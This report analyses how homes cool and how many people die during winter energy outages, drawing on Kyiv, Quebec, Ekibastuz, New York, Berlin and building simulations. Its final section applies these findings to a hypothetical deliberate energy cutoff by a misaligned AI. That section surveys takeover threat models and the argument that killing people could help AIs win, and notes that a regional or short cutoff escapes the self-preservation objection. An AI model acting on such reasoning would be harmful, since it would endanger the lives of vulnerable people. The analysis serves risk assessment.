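On 3 November 2026, Russia carried out its largest attack of the year on Ukraine's energy system, and Kyiv has had power cuts almost every day since, Doluda reports. She describes an 86-year-old woman with a broken foot who waited more than four hours in a car outside her building until the lift worked again, because her son could not carry her to the 13th floor.

Andriy Harasym surveyed 170 Kyiv readers of the news site Texty between 6 and 12 November (*A 20-kilogram scooter on the 12th floor*, 2026). Two-thirds had gone more than 12 hours without electricity at a stretch in the previous week, and a quarter had gone at least 20 hours. People with long outages were probably more likely to answer, so the citywide figures are probably lower. More than half of respondents said the power went on or off at times that did not match the published schedule, which makes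 it hard for an old person to plan a trip downstairs.

So far the heat is mostly on. UNN's *В Киеве стабилизировали ситуацию с отоплением и водой, но с электричеством сложнее* (2026) reports that on 2 December heating and water supplies in Kyiv were working normally, and five districts had warming points open because of power cuts. TSN's *Місто замерзає* (2026) reports that in late November thousands of people in Ukrainka, a town south of Kyiv, had no district heating, and their flats were at 11 °C and growing mould.

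Many residents of Kyiv have left before the frost. The number of long-term rentals on offer in the city rose by 66% in two months, according to *Kyiv's housing market feels the chill as residents escape ahead of winter* (Culverwell, 2026). People are leaving because of both the bombardment and the prospect of a winter without heat. Those who move out in October can choose somewhere with a stove and take their elderly relatives down while the lift still works.

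## Quebec, Ekibastuz, New York and Berlin: cold-climate homes that depend on outside energy

Kyiv lost its heating in wartime, but other places with cold winters have lost their energy supply, or nearly lost it, in peacetime. An ice storm cut off southern Quebec's electricity in January 1998, district heating failed in the Kazakh city of Ekibastuz in November 2022, New York nearly ran out of gas a month later, and arson left part of Berlin without power in January 2026. Accounts of these events mention few deaths from cold, or none. Only Quebec has enough data to check those accounts, and in its worst-hit region the death rate rose by about a fifth.

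### What homes in cold countries run on

Gas heats about three-quarters of homes in England and Wales. In Germany it heats a little over half, while oil and district heating each serve about a sixth. About two-thirds of Danish homes have district heating. Most homes in Norway and Quebec heat with electricity, using plain heaters or heat pumps.

Nearly all of these systems stop in a power cut, including the ones that burn fuel:

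| Heating | What it needs | In a power cut |
|---|---|---|
| Gas boiler | Gas, plus about 100 watts for the pump, fan and controls | Stops |
| Oil boiler | Oil from a tank, plus electricity for the burner and pump | Stops |
| Electric heaters | Several kilowatts for a whole house | Stop |
| Heat pump | A third to a half of the heat it delivers, as electricity | Stops |
| District heating | Hot water from the plant, plus electricity for the building's pump | Usually stops |
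| Wood stove | Wood and a chimney | Keeps working |

A household with a boiler needs far less backup power than one with electric heating. The home in the first section, which loses 150 watts per degree, needs 4.5 kilowatts of heat to stay at 20 °C when it is −10 °C outside. Electric heaters would draw all of that from the grid, but a boiler needs only about 100 watts of electricity to deliver it. A one-kilowatt-hour battery could run the boiler for ten hours, or the heaters for 13 minutes. Few homes have such a battery, or a boiler wired so that it can use one.

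Without backup power, people heat their homes with whatever burns without electricity. A wood stove is the best option because it has a chimney and its fuel can be stored for months. People can also light many gas cookers with a match, as they did in Kyiv and Texas, but the cookers release their fumes into the room. Stored heating oil doesn't help unless the household also has a generator.

### Quebec: up to a month without power

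Freezing rain fell on southern Quebec and eastern Ontario for most of a week in January 1998, and the weight of the ice brought down power lines and pylons. Sweden, which has a similar climate, sent a surgeon and an engineer to study the effects. Their report, *The ice storm in eastern Canada* (Swedish National Board of Health and Welfare, 2000), states that 1.4 million households, or almost three million people, had no power on 9 January. About 900,000 people in Quebec were still without it on 11 January, 400,000 on 22 January and at least 150,000 on 27 January. The last customers got their power back on 6 February.

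The temperature was about 0 °C while the rain fell, but by 12 January it had dropped to −20 °C in some areas. Homes in Montreal were heated mainly by electricity or oil, and both kinds of heating had failed.

The Swedish report attributes 30 deaths directly to the storm. Ten people died of burns, six of carbon monoxide poisoning, five of hypothermia, four in falls from roofs and five of other injuries, though the report's summary gives six hypothermia deaths. Other counts range from 21 deaths in Quebec to "as many as 35", the figure in The Canadian Encyclopedia's *Ice Storm of 1998*. *Assessing health impacts of the December 2013 Ice storm in Ontario, Canada* gives 28 deaths for eastern Canada and another 19 for the north-eastern United States.

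Like the official count in Texas, these lists are a poor guide to deaths from heart and lung disease. The best evidence on those deaths comes from Montérégie, a region of 1.3 million people south of Montreal, where nearly everyone lost power and outages lasted from two to four weeks. Tremblay, Jacques and colleagues (1998), in *Les impacts du verglas de 1998 sur la santé des Montérégiens*, compared deaths there with those of the previous year. Between 6 and 31 January, 924 residents died, against 733 in 1997. After adjustment for age, the death rate was 22% higher. Most of the extra deaths were among people over 60, and the rise was larger for women than for men. Dividing the counts by the number of days gives the following:

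| Deaths per day in Montérégie | 1997 | 1998 |
|---|---|---|
| 6 to 31 January | 28 | 36 |
| February | 24 | 30 |
| March | 23 | 24 |

If the 22% also applies to February, as Tremblay and colleagues indicate, there were about 320 extra deaths over the two months, or 24 per 100,000 residents. The official list has 18 deaths for the region. The true excess was slightly higher than 320, because the data exclude about 30 deaths that coroners were investigating.

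A single earlier year is a weak baseline, and Tremblay and colleagues write that their study cannot establish that the storm caused the rise. Several things suggest that it did. Chance variation between two such periods is about 40 deaths, while the difference in January alone was 191. January 1997 had more deaths per day than the two months after it, so its death rate was not unusually low. Respiratory deaths rose by 58% and circulatory deaths by 23%, as one would expect from cold, and the excess faded over several weeks.

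Influenza is the most plausible rival explanation for the increase in deaths, because cases were rising in clinics and shelters. But an ordinary epidemic should have raised deaths across the province, and regions less affected by the storm had no similar increase. The storm may also have helped influenza to spread, since as many as 20 to 30 people crowded into some private homes.

Some of the excess probably came from missed medical care. In January, hospital admissions in Montérégie were 11% lower than a year earlier, then 9% higher in February and 11% higher in March. In interviews after the storm, 5% of families in the region said someone had needed medical attention and could not get it, mostly because of bad roads or closed clinics.

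Hardly anyone in Montérégie froze to death, but the region's overall toll in January was about 3.5 extra deaths per 100,000 people a week, close to the 3.8 per 100,000 in Texas during the week of its blackout.

### Ekibastuz: heat returns, but flats stay cold

Ekibastuz, a city of about 150,000 people in north-eastern Kazakhstan, gets its heat from a coal-fired plant. On the night of 27 November 2022, with the temperature between −25 and −30 °C, several boilers shut down and pipes ruptured. At 01:30 the next morning, 17 residential buildings had no heat (Kazinform, *State of emergency declared in Ekibastuz*). The outage soon spread to 149 apartment blocks and 114 private houses (Kazinform, *33 apartment blocks, school left unheated in Rudnyi town of Kostanay region*). A minister called the failure the largest accident in the city's history (Prime Minister of Kazakhstan, *Briefing after Government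 session*).

Parts of Ekibastuz had no heating for more than a week. Jordan News' *Power cuts in -30°C spark anger in Kazakhstan* describes long icicles inside apartments and residents burning anything they could find.

After a failure like this, frozen pipes keep homes cold even once the plant is repaired. Water expands by about 9% when it freezes, so a plug of ice in a pipe or radiator squeezes the water trapped behind it until the metal splits. The ice seals the split, so residents may discover it only when the heat comes back and water pours into the room. To replace one radiator, crews have to shut off the pipe that feeds a whole column of flats, which leaves the neighbours cold as well.

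A building manager can prevent this by draining the system in time. But a drained building cannot use even lukewarm water from a partly working plant, and crews must refill the pipes and let out the air before the radiators will warm up. The manager has little time to decide when it is −27 °C outside. By the cooling formula in the first section, a home that starts at 20 °C would reach 0 °C after about 55 hours if its time constant is 100 hours, and after about 17 hours if it is 30. Pipes in stairwells and outer walls freeze sooner.

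In Ekibastuz, the heating units in the basements of all the affected blocks were running by 5 December, but about 1,200 apartments still had no heat, according to Qazmonitor. The authorities lifted the state of emergency on 8 December, according to the Malay Mail (2022). The Prime Minister of Kazakhstan's *Ekibastuz to carry out extensive repairs to city heating system* reports that on 7 February 2023, ten weeks after the failure, the government was still working to stabilise temperatures in people's homes. Kyiv also had difficulty restoring heat to homes three years later.

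No count of deaths from cold in Ekibastuz appears to have been published, and a small toll would have been easy to miss. If each of the 149 blocks housed 250 people, about 37,000 people lost their heat. At Kazakhstan's ordinary death rate of about 7 per 1,000 a year, five would have died in a normal week. If the cold had doubled their death rate, five more would have died that week, which is hardly more than the chance variation in the city's weekly total. The lack of reported deaths therefore shows only that there was no mass death from hypothermia.

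### New York: the gas supply that almost failed

In December 2022, Winter Storm Elliott froze gas wells across the eastern United States just as demand for heating rose. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) and NERC, which sets reliability standards for North American grids, investigated. Their *Inquiry into Bulk-Power System Operations During December 2022 Winter Storm Elliott* (2023) describes how close New York came to losing its gas supply.

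Consolidated Edison supplies gas to Manhattan, the Bronx and parts of Queens and Westchester County. Between midnight at the start of 23 December and 14:00 on the 24th, the average pressure at the stations where it receives gas from long-distance pipelines fell by 45%. The company drew on its stored liquefied gas, ordered power and steam plants to stop burning gas, and asked the public to use less. By then it had reached at least the seventh of 11 emergency steps, the last of which is to cut off homes. The cold eased on Christmas Day and the pressure recovered. In a statement published by FERC, NERC's president, Jim Robb, said it was "highly likely" that the city's gas service would have been disrupted without the warmer weather.

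The gas never failed, so nobody died for lack of it. Elsewhere in the storm, grid operators cut electricity to hundreds of thousands of customers, mostly for several hours. E&E News' *Why the U.S. needs a grid that’s ‘bigger than the weather’* reports that nobody attributed any deaths to the outages. New York's daily average temperatures on 23 and 24 December were about −8 and −9 °C, well above the −18 °C for which the company plans its supply.

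The most important part of the New York case is how long repairs would have taken. FERC and NERC estimated that if 130,000 customers had lost gas, restoring it would have taken five to seven weeks, depending on how much help other utilities could send. If most of the system had failed, more than a million customers would have lost gas, and Consolidated Edison estimated that restoring it would have taken months even with outside help. A customer is an account, which can be a single flat or a whole building.

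When an operator reconnects a circuit, electricity returns to every home on it at once. Restoring gas takes longer because pilot lights go out when the pressure drops, and gas would escape from the unlit appliances if the pressure returned. Air can also get into the pipes. Workers therefore have to close the valve at every building before they flush the air from the mains, restore the pressure and check for leaks. They then go back to every building to open the valve and relight the appliances one at a time. Someone has to let them in, so the work takes longer when residents have gone to stay with relatives.

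The estimate for 130,000 customers implies a pace of about 2,700 to 3,700 a day, so a million customers would take nine to twelve months. Outside crews would shorten this, but the work would have to go several times as fast to finish before winter ends.

FERC and NERC overstate the cold when they write that people would have been without heat for months with outdoor temperatures in single digits Fahrenheit (below about −12 °C). Daily averages stayed above that level even during the storm, and an average January day in New York is slightly above freezing. Many homes would still have become too cold for old people to live in. FERC and NERC also expect extensive damage from broken water pipes.

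While the gas was off, electric heaters could have kept one room per home tolerable, as long as the grid and the wiring of old buildings could carry the load. A million households each running one 1.5-kilowatt heater would have added 1.5 gigawatts to demand when power stations in the city had been told to stop burning gas.

An electrical grid with undamaged equipment can recover within hours, whereas a gas network that has lost pressure needs a visit to every building even if nothing is broken. But a damaged grid can take as long to restore as a gas network, or longer. Quebec's last customers waited a month for electricity because the lines had collapsed.

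### Berlin: four days in January

On 3 January 2026, arson destroyed power cables in south-west Berlin. According to OSW's *Consequences of the Berlin blackout*, about 45,000 households (some 100,000 people) and 74 care homes for elderly and ill people lost power. It was the city's longest power cut since 1945. RTÉ's *Power back on in Berlin after longest blackout since WWII* (2026) reports that many residents spent more than four days without power and heating in freezing weather. Only a third of the households had power again by 6 January, and the rest got it back on the 7th.

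DW's *Berlin blackouts cast light on infrastructure in Germany* (2026) explains that almost all of Berlin's 36,000 kilometres of cable are underground, so it was clear from the start that repairs would take days. Buried cables are harder to reach but safer from ice. The Swedish report gives them as one reason Ottawa suffered less than Montreal in 1998.

If the outdoor temperature averaged −5 °C, a slow-cooling home (time constant 100 hours) would have fallen from 20 °C to about 3 °C in four and a half days. Such a home gave people a day or two to decide what to do, but it could not keep a frail person safe through an outage that long. The Red Cross set up heated shelters with beds, the city paid for hotel rooms, and soldiers refuelled emergency generators. Residents complained that there were too few generators and that they did not know where to go. The city declared a state of emergency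 only on the second day.

OSW, RTÉ and DW report no deaths, but as in Ekibastuz, too few people were affected for this to be strong evidence that the outage caused none. At the Texan rate of 3.8 per 100,000, it would have caused about four extra deaths, while about 15 people in a German population of 100,000 would die in four and a half days anyway.

The care homes are a better place to look for extra deaths. If the 74 homes had about 70 residents each, some 5,000 very frail people were affected. In Texas, nursing homes that lost power or water had about 500 extra deaths per 100,000 residents in the weeks after the storm. The same effect in Berlin would mean about 25 extra deaths over four weeks. Around 100 residents would normally die in that time, so a comparison with other Berlin care homes might detect the increase. It would have to allow for homes that had generators or moved their residents.

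### Why fewer people froze than in Texas

Hypothermia killed a smaller share of people in Montérégie than in Texas. In Texas, where the average outage lasted 42 hours, it killed about 0.9 per 100,000 people who lost power. In Montérégie it killed two people out of 1.3 million, or 0.15 per 100,000, although most residents had no electricity for at least two weeks and the temperature fell much lower than in Texas.

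Insulation cannot be the whole explanation, because any unheated house will be nearly as cold as the outdoors after two weeks. It matters more when the house has another source of heat. At −20 °C outside, a wood stove that gives off 5 kilowatts can keep a house at about 13 °C if the house loses 150 watts for each degree of difference between indoors and outdoors. In a leaky house that loses 400 watts per degree, the same stove would keep the temperature at only about −8 °C, unless the family closed off a single room and heated only that.

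Many of the single-family houses around Montreal had wood stoves or fireplaces. The provincial government set up a "firewood front" that cut up fallen trees and distributed the wood, at a cost of 5 to 6 million Canadian dollars. About 10% of the affected population used a generator, and the authorities had lent out almost a third of the generators. Improvised heating also caused carbon monoxide poisoning. In the first two weeks, Montérégie had nearly twice as many cases as in all of 1997. The gas killed six people in Quebec, all aged 67 or older.

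Leaving home probably saved more lives than any equipment. Depending on the region, 25 to 56% of Quebec's affected population moved out, compared with 18% of Texans who lost power. Most went to relatives, friends or neighbours. About 140,000 people spent at least one night in one of the 454 public shelters, with no more than 17,800 there at once. Quebecers also had several days near 0 °C in which to move before the severe cold arrived, whereas in Texas it was already freezing when the power failed.

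Berlin's outage was short and affected only a small part of the city, so almost everyone had heated homes, hotels and hospitals within a few kilometres. Other German states sent generators and firefighters. Quebec's repair crews had help from western Canada and the United States. Ekibastuz's outage was long and began in cold weather, and without data on deaths nobody can say how well its residents were protected.

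Some people will not leave an unheated home voluntarily. In a survey of 3,685 people in Montérégie, 35% said they would stay overnight only if their home was at least 15 °C, while 17% would tolerate temperatures below 5 °C. From 12 January, police and soldiers went door to door to fetch people who had stayed in unheated homes, and removed some by force. Home-care services had trouble working out which patients were at special risk and where they were.

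## How long buildings stay liveable without power

How long people could safely stay at home during the outages in Kyiv, Quebec and Berlin depended partly on the building, but the outages also differed in length, weather and outside help. Engineers can isolate the effect of the building by simulating different homes in the same outage and weather.

### A winter week and a summer week in New York

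In 2012 Hurricane Sandy cut power to more than a million New Yorkers in mild autumn weather. *Baby It's Cold Inside* (2014), by Urban Green Council, a non-profit that promotes sustainable building, describes what a week-long blackout would have done in harsher weather. The modellers simulated a detached house, a row house, and flats in a low-rise brick building, an older brick tower, a newer brick tower and an all-glass tower. They modelled each both as it typically exists in New York and as a "high-performing" version with thicker insulation, triple-glazed windows, sunshades and about 90% less air leakage.

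The winter weather was taken from 19 to 26 January 2013, a cold spell but not an extreme one. The summer weather was taken from the first week of July 2012, when the temperature passed 32 °C on four days.

| Home | Winter, after three days | Winter, after a week | Summer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical detached house | 2 °C | Below freezing | Almost 32 °C on the first day |
| Typical brick tower | About 7 °C | 0 to 6 °C | Above 29 °C by the end of the week |
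| Typical glass tower | About 7 °C | 0 to 6 °C | Above 35 °C on day four, then over 38 °C |
| High-performing detached house | Above 16 °C | Above 12 °C | Above 32 °C |
| High-performing brick tower | Well above 10 °C | Above 12 °C | Never above 29 °C |
| High-performing glass tower | Well above 10 °C | Above 12 °C | 31 °C |

If the outdoor temperature averaged −5 °C, the winter figures imply a thermal time constant of about 50 hours for the typical detached house, 95 hours for the typical tower flat and more than 300 hours for the high-performing house. A detached house loses heat on all sides, whereas each simulated tower flat had only one outside wall.

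The modellers chose north-facing flats for winter and south-facing ones for summer, so many real flats would stay liveable longer. But the summer week they modelled was dry, and the same indoor temperatures would be more dangerous in humid air. Urban Green Council does not estimate deaths.

### Six American cities

In a larger study at three US Department of Energy laboratories, *Enhancing Resilience in Buildings Through Energy Efficiency*, Franconi, Troup and colleagues (2023) simulated seven days without power in six cities, using a real cold spell and a real heatwave from each city's records. They modelled existing detached houses first as they are, then with the insulation and windows that the 2021 model energy code requires, and then with those that the much stricter Passive House standard requires. They also modelled new houses and blocks of flats.

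The study measured liveability by "standard effective temperature", which combines air temperature, humidity, radiant heat, air movement, clothing and activity. A home failed once it had built up 120 degree-hours below about 12 °C or above 30 °C, for example by being five degrees too cold for 24 hours. The table gives the days until the median house failed, with seven meaning that it lasted the whole week. The three numbers are for the existing house, the house upgraded to the code and the house upgraded to the Passive House standard.

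| City | Average outdoors, cold spell | Days liveable in the cold | Average outdoors, heatwave | Days liveable in the heat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 11 °C | 7 / 7 / 7 | 24 °C | 7 / 7 / 7 |
| Houston | 4 °C | 3.8 / 6.9 / 7 | 30 °C | 4.0 / 7 / 7 |
| Portland, Oregon | −1 °C | 1.1 / 2.4 / 6.8 | 26 °C | 4.7 / 5.5 / 7 |
| Atlanta | −3 °C | 1.4 / 2.3 / 7 | 29 °C | 2.9 / 7 / 7 |
| Detroit | −8 °C | 0.9 / 1.7 / 2.4 | 26 °C | 6.8 / 7 / 7 |
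| Minneapolis | −15 °C | 0.6 / 1.2 / 1.8 | 28 °C | 7 / 7 / 7 |

The test is lenient, because a home that stayed at 13 °C all week would pass. The World Health Organization's safe minimum is 18 °C, so frail people would be in danger well before these times.

In Detroit and Minneapolis, even the best upgrade kept the median house liveable in the cold for only about a day and a half longer. The high-performing New York homes stayed liveable for a week, but in milder weather. They were also far more airtight, and draughts can cancel much of the benefit of thick insulation. Franconi and colleagues list only windows, walls, ceilings and floors among their improvements.

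Upgrading an existing house to the code cost about $140 per square metre of floor, while building a new house to it cost $8 to $14 per square metre more than building to the 2006 code. Counting energy savings, lower emissions and lives saved, meeting the code paid for itself in all six cities for new detached houses but in none for existing ones.

### The estimate of lives saved

Franconi and colleagues also estimated deaths, by entering the average indoor temperature of each day into the exposure-response curves of Gasparrini and colleagues. These are their results for the median existing house, assuming that everyone in the county lived in one:

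| County and event | Deaths in a week, existing house | Upgraded to code | Upgraded to Passive House |
|---|---|---|---|
| Houston's, cold | 63 | 43 | 19 |
| Houston's, heat | 52 | 10 | 2 |
| Los Angeles, heat | 241 | 114 | 38 |
| Detroit's, cold | 36 | 30 | 25 |
| Minneapolis's, cold | 39 | 32 | 25 |

The figure of 39 deaths for Minneapolis is implausibly low. The county has about 1.3 million people, so that is about 3 deaths per 100,000 after a week without heating at −15 °C. Texas had 3.8 per 100,000 after an average of 42 hours in milder weather.

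The error arises because the curves are based on outdoor temperatures in places where the heating works. Franconi and colleagues treat being in a 0 °C bedroom as equivalent to living through an ordinary winter day when it is 0 °C outdoors. The error in the Phoenix simulation was probably in the opposite direction.

Franconi and colleagues' method may undercount deaths, and this bias also affects comparisons between buildings, because a curve that understates the danger of a freezing bedroom also understates the benefit of a warm one. They acknowledge the possible undercount but argue that the bias largely cancels out in such comparisons. They estimate that upgrades would save the most lives in Los Angeles, where the median house stayed liveable all week without any upgrade, so their estimates of deaths and of liveability don't agree well with each other.

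They tested the method on the Texas freeze of 2021. It estimated about 200 deaths in Harris County, which they considered close to the county's share of the state's excess deaths, 247 of 755. This match is not evidence that the method works. The figure of 247 assumes that the county has a third of the state's people, but it has about 16%, so its share would be about 120. The simulated deaths also cover 22 days, while the 755 cover only one week. In the coldest of the simulated houses, the indoor temperature stayed below 10 °C for eight days, while the real outages in the county averaged 49 hours.

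### Measured cooling rates

Smart thermostat readings can be used to check the simulated temperatures. In *Estimating time constants for over 10,000 residential buildings in North America*, John, Vallianos and colleagues (2018) used a year of readings taken every five minutes. They fitted the cooling formula from the first section to each period of more than three hours when the heating or cooling was off and the outdoor temperature hardly changed.

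From October to May, most homes had time constants between 15 and 55 hours. Older homes were mostly at the low end, and newer ones varied widely. A time constant of 30 hours is fairly typical of North American homes, and a home with one of 100 hours is unusually slow to cool. Time constants over a long outage are probably somewhat higher, because short measurements mostly capture the first few hours, when the air and furniture cool quickly while the walls are still warm.

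Few experiments have left whole houses unheated for days. *Winter Thermal Resilience of Lightweight and Ground-Coupled Mediumweight Buildings* (2025) describes one in Zielona Góra, Poland, with two empty houses of identical layout. One has a timber frame filled and covered with 34 cm of mineral wool. The other has concrete-block walls with 20 cm of wool, and a bare concrete floor in contact with the ground. The researchers heated both to 21 °C, then switched the heating off, once in late December 2024 and again in February 2025.

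| | Timber house | Masonry house |
|---|---|---|
| Hours above 15 °C, December (average 0.7 °C outdoors) | 27 | 60 |
| Hours above 15 °C, February (average about −4.5 °C) | 31 | 61 |
| Lowest indoor temperature, February | 6.5 °C | Above 13 °C |

The cooling formula gives time constants of about 80 hours for the timber house and 170 for the masonry one, based on the December results. The masonry house lasted as long in February as in December although February was colder, probably because a month of heating had warmed the soil under its floor, which then gave heat back. Both houses are well insulated, so the difference comes mainly from the weight of the walls and the contact with the ground. The ventilation kept running throughout, but it would have stopped in a real power cut.

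The Polish researchers also cite simulations of homes that fared worse. In one, an unimproved house in a Houston winter storm fell below 15 °C after two hours. With insulation and draught-proofing, it took 31 hours. In another, Canadian homes that met the building code fell below −5 °C within four days.

Few measurements of heavy apartment blocks cover several days, but a rough calculation gives an idea of how they behave. A 60-square-metre flat in a concrete block stores about 4,300 watt-hours of heat per degree. Dividing this figure by a flat's heat loss gives its time constant.

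| Flat | Heat loss per degree | Time constant |
|---|---|---|
| Middle floor, uninsulated wall, ordinary windows, some draughts | 63 watts | 68 hours |
| Top floor of the same block, thinly insulated roof | 111 watts | 39 hours |
| Middle floor, insulated wall, good windows, few draughts | 29 watts | About 150 hours |

The middle-floor flats stay warm longer because they lose heat through only one wall, as long as the neighbouring flats cool at the same rate. The roof nearly doubles the top flat's heat loss.

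Tall buildings also lose heat through their lift shafts. Fabris (2015) explains in *Elevator shafts a major source of heat loss in New York City* that warm air rises and escapes at the top, which draws cold air in at the bottom. This airflow needs no electricity, so it would continue in a blackout until the building was nearly as cold as the street.

### When insulation traps heat

In summer, sunshine, people and appliances add heat to a home, and the home warms until it loses heat as fast as it gains it:

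final difference from outdoors = heat gained / heat lost per degree

Suppose the middle-floor flat gains an average of 500 watts, mostly from sunlight through its windows.

| Flat in summer | Heat gained | Heat lost per degree | Final temperature above the outdoor average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uninsulated, windows shut | 500 watts | 63 watts | 8 °C |
| Insulated and airtight, windows shut | 500 watts | 29 watts | 17 °C |
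| Insulated and airtight, windows shaded | 200 watts | 29 watts | 7 °C |
| Insulated and airtight, windows open | 500 watts | 179 watts | 3 °C |

The insulated flat with closed windows ends up hottest, but it takes longer to reach its final temperature. If the insulated and uninsulated flats both start at 24 °C and the outdoor average is 28 °C, they reach about 27 °C after one day and 32 °C after three. After a week, the insulated flat is at 38 °C and the uninsulated one at 35 °C. Insulation therefore helps in a short outage, or wherever it is hotter outside than in, as in the Austin simulation, but it can become dangerous in a long outage.

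Franconi and colleagues found the same pattern when they modelled a real two-storey assisted living facility near Houston that houses 97 older people. They compared it with a version built to the standards of about 20 years earlier, which had less insulation and more air leaks. In a simulated blackout during a six-day heatwave, the older version heated up faster on the first day. After that it was cooler, because the modern building held on to the sun's heat overnight.

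Changing one feature of the modern building had very different effects in the two seasons. The heat column shows the change in residents' exposure to temperatures above 30 °C, and the cold column shows the change in hours at temperatures too low for vulnerable people.

| Change | Heatwave | Three-day freeze |
|---|---|---|
| Opening windows when it is cooler outside | −62% | – |
| Solar film on the windows | −27% | +4% |
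| Interior shades | −9% | −4% |
| More wall insulation | −4% | −8% |
| Reflective wall coating | −4% | +1% |
| Sealing air leaks | +20% | −24% |

Opening the windows protected against the heat better than any building work, and it costs nothing. But the facility's bedroom windows open only partway, for security, as they did at Hollywood Hills. Interior shades helped in both hot and cold weather because people can raise or lower them as needed.

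Bedrooms stopped being liveable after an average of 76 hours of the heatwave, but the time varied greatly between rooms. Four upper-floor corner rooms with large windows became unliveable within 48 hours, while a ground-floor room with little glass stayed liveable for 96 hours. A manager without backup power could gain a day or two by moving residents downstairs. Bedrooms under the roof were also a major risk in France's 2003 heatwave.

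Franconi and colleagues conclude that such a building needs backup power or a plan to move its residents quickly. Running all its services through the three-day freeze would have taken about 9,800 kilowatt-hours, or 100 per resident. Efficient lighting, the best of the measures they tested, reduced this by only 8%.

Upgrades can also make ordinary houses hotter. In Portland, bringing the worst-performing 5% of houses up to the code increased their exposure to heat by 18%. Franconi and colleagues attribute such overheating partly to codes for cool climates, which require less protection from the sun. Alex Wilson, who runs the Resilient Design Institute, writes in the study's foreword that older houses on the Gulf Coast often fared better than newer ones in the long outage after Hurricane Katrina in 2005. The older houses had porches to shade the windows and rooms laid out to catch the breeze.

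Heavy walls slow a home's warming in summer and its cooling in winter. In summer they help most where nights are cool and people can open the windows, because the walls then lose overnight the heat they absorbed during the day. If the nights stay hot, the walls warm a little more each day and keep the bedrooms hot after dark. In the thermostat data, the same North American homes had time constants from under one hour to 18 hours between June and September, and John and colleagues think the main reason is that people had opened their windows.

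A sealed glass tower combines most of these disadvantages. It takes in a lot of sun, has little heavy material to absorb the heat, and depends on fans for fresh air. The glass tower in the New York simulation passed 38 °C even with some extra air at night to represent open windows, so flats whose windows don't open would get hotter. Their residents would also have to leave by the stairs and might have no running water, as in New York in 2003.

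### Winter deaths in mild and cold countries

European countries with better-insulated homes have fewer extra deaths in winter, which is consistent with these simulations. *Excess winter mortality in Europe* (2003) compares deaths from December to March with those in the rest of the year in 14 countries between 1988 and 1997. The winter death rate was 28% higher in Portugal, 21% in Spain and Ireland, and 18% in Britain and Greece, while the Nordic countries had much smaller rises. Portugal's excess was about 8,800 deaths a year, or nearly 90 per 100,000 people.

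The study attributes these differences to housing. Portuguese and Greek homes had little insulation or double glazing, and countries with more cavity-wall insulation, floor insulation and double glazing tended to have smaller winter rises in deaths. But the countries with poor housing were also poorer and spent less on health care, and a comparison of 14 national averages cannot separate these causes.

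*Excess winter deaths in Europe* (Fowler, Southgate and colleagues, 2014) repeated the comparison for 31 countries from 2002 to 2011. Winter deaths again rose more in the south, and average winter temperature accounted for about half of the variation between countries. Malta, Portugal, Spain and Cyprus were significantly above the average, but so was Belgium, which the contrast between mild and cold climates does not explain.

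In *The Excess Winter Deaths Measure* (2016), Hajat and Gasparrini analysed almost 780,000 deaths in London and called the measure fundamentally biased. It defines winter as December to March, so any cold deaths in November or April count as part of the normal level. A deadly summer heatwave also raises the normal level, which makes the winter look safer. *Excess winter deaths in 30 European countries 1980-2013* (2015) found the usual method fairly accurate in only two of the 30 countries. It recommends heating degree days instead, which add up how far each day's temperature falls below the level at which people need heating.

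Infections also contribute to winter deaths. *Excess winter mortality in Finland, 1971–2019* lists influenza-like infections and low temperatures as the most important causes. People's habits may matter as much as their houses. *Excess Winter Mortality and Cold Temperatures in a Subtropical City, Guangzhou, China* reports excess winter mortality of 25.7%, nearly as high as Portugal's, and suggests that people in warm places adapt poorly to cold, both physically and in their behaviour.

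A comparison within one country avoids some of these difficulties. *Evidence of social deprivation on the spatial patterns of excess winter mortality* covers deaths from heart and circulatory disease in Portugal's municipalities from 2002 to 2011. The winter excess was generally larger inland, where winters are colder, than on the coast. Colder winters therefore seem to bring more deaths where housing is broadly similar, which supports the view that better housing partly explains the low Nordic figures.

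These data all come from winters when the heating worked. To compare the two kinds of home in an outage, suppose a Finnish home with a time constant of 150 hours starts at 20 °C when it is −10 °C outside, and an inland Portuguese home with a time constant of 30 hours starts at 16 °C when it is 8 °C outside.

| Time without heating | Finnish home | Portuguese home |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 16 °C | 12 °C |
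| 3 days | 9 °C | 9 °C |
| 7 days | 0 °C | 8 °C |

The Finnish home is warmer than the Portuguese home for the first three days but much colder by the end of the week. By then its pipes are about to freeze, while the Portuguese home is only a few degrees colder than its residents may be used to.

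## How climate, season and housing would shape a deliberate cutoff by AI

No AI is known to have cut off people's energy on purpose. Storms, technical faults, arson and war caused the outages in the previous sections. The death tolls from those outages are still the best guide to a deliberate cutoff by a misaligned AI, because a flat cools at the same rate whatever stopped the radiators. A deliberate cutoff could differ from them in timing, length and the area affected.

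### Who expects a cutoff, and who doubts it

According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), people who fear a rogue AI imagine that it might cripple infrastructure with a massive cyberattack, help make biological weapons or seize political power. One respondent in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, expects misaligned AI agents to be capable of sustained attacks on critical infrastructure by 2030. Another thinks many narrow AI systems, some of them managing power grids, are more likely than a single superintelligence. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of an exercise at the RAND Corporation in which participants played senior US officials responding to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents.

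People who give these warnings rarely estimate how many would die of heat or cold. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) compares 12 published scenarios in which people lose control of AI, but measures their severity by economic damage. The best-known guesses about deaths cover AI takeover in general. Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* guesses that about half of all people would die if misaligned AIs took over, with a 25% chance of extinction. One reason it gives for the deaths is that killing many people might help the AIs to win. A cutoff could serve that purpose, but the notes do not discuss energy, and their author calls them "pretty low-effort".

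Michael Vermeer, a scientist at RAND, is more sceptical. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, he writes that his team began with the hypothesis that people are too adaptable, numerous and widely dispersed for an AI to wipe out. The team studied nuclear war, pathogens and climate change, but not the loss of energy. It concluded that causing extinction would be very hard, though not impossible, and that the AI would have to be able to operate without people. A commenter on *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*, a reply to the team, argues that an AI already in control of a population could kill it even with simple technology, and would be in no hurry.

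Other sceptics point out that AI needs electricity more than people do. AI Impacts, a research group, argues that an AI that killed everyone would also doom itself, because people run the power plants and make the chips, which last only five to seven years. *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech* likewise argues that an AI would endanger itself by destroying the grid. This is a good argument against a permanent global cutoff by an AI that still depends on human workers. It is weaker against an outage limited to one region or a few weeks, and it does not apply to an AI that does not care whether it survives.

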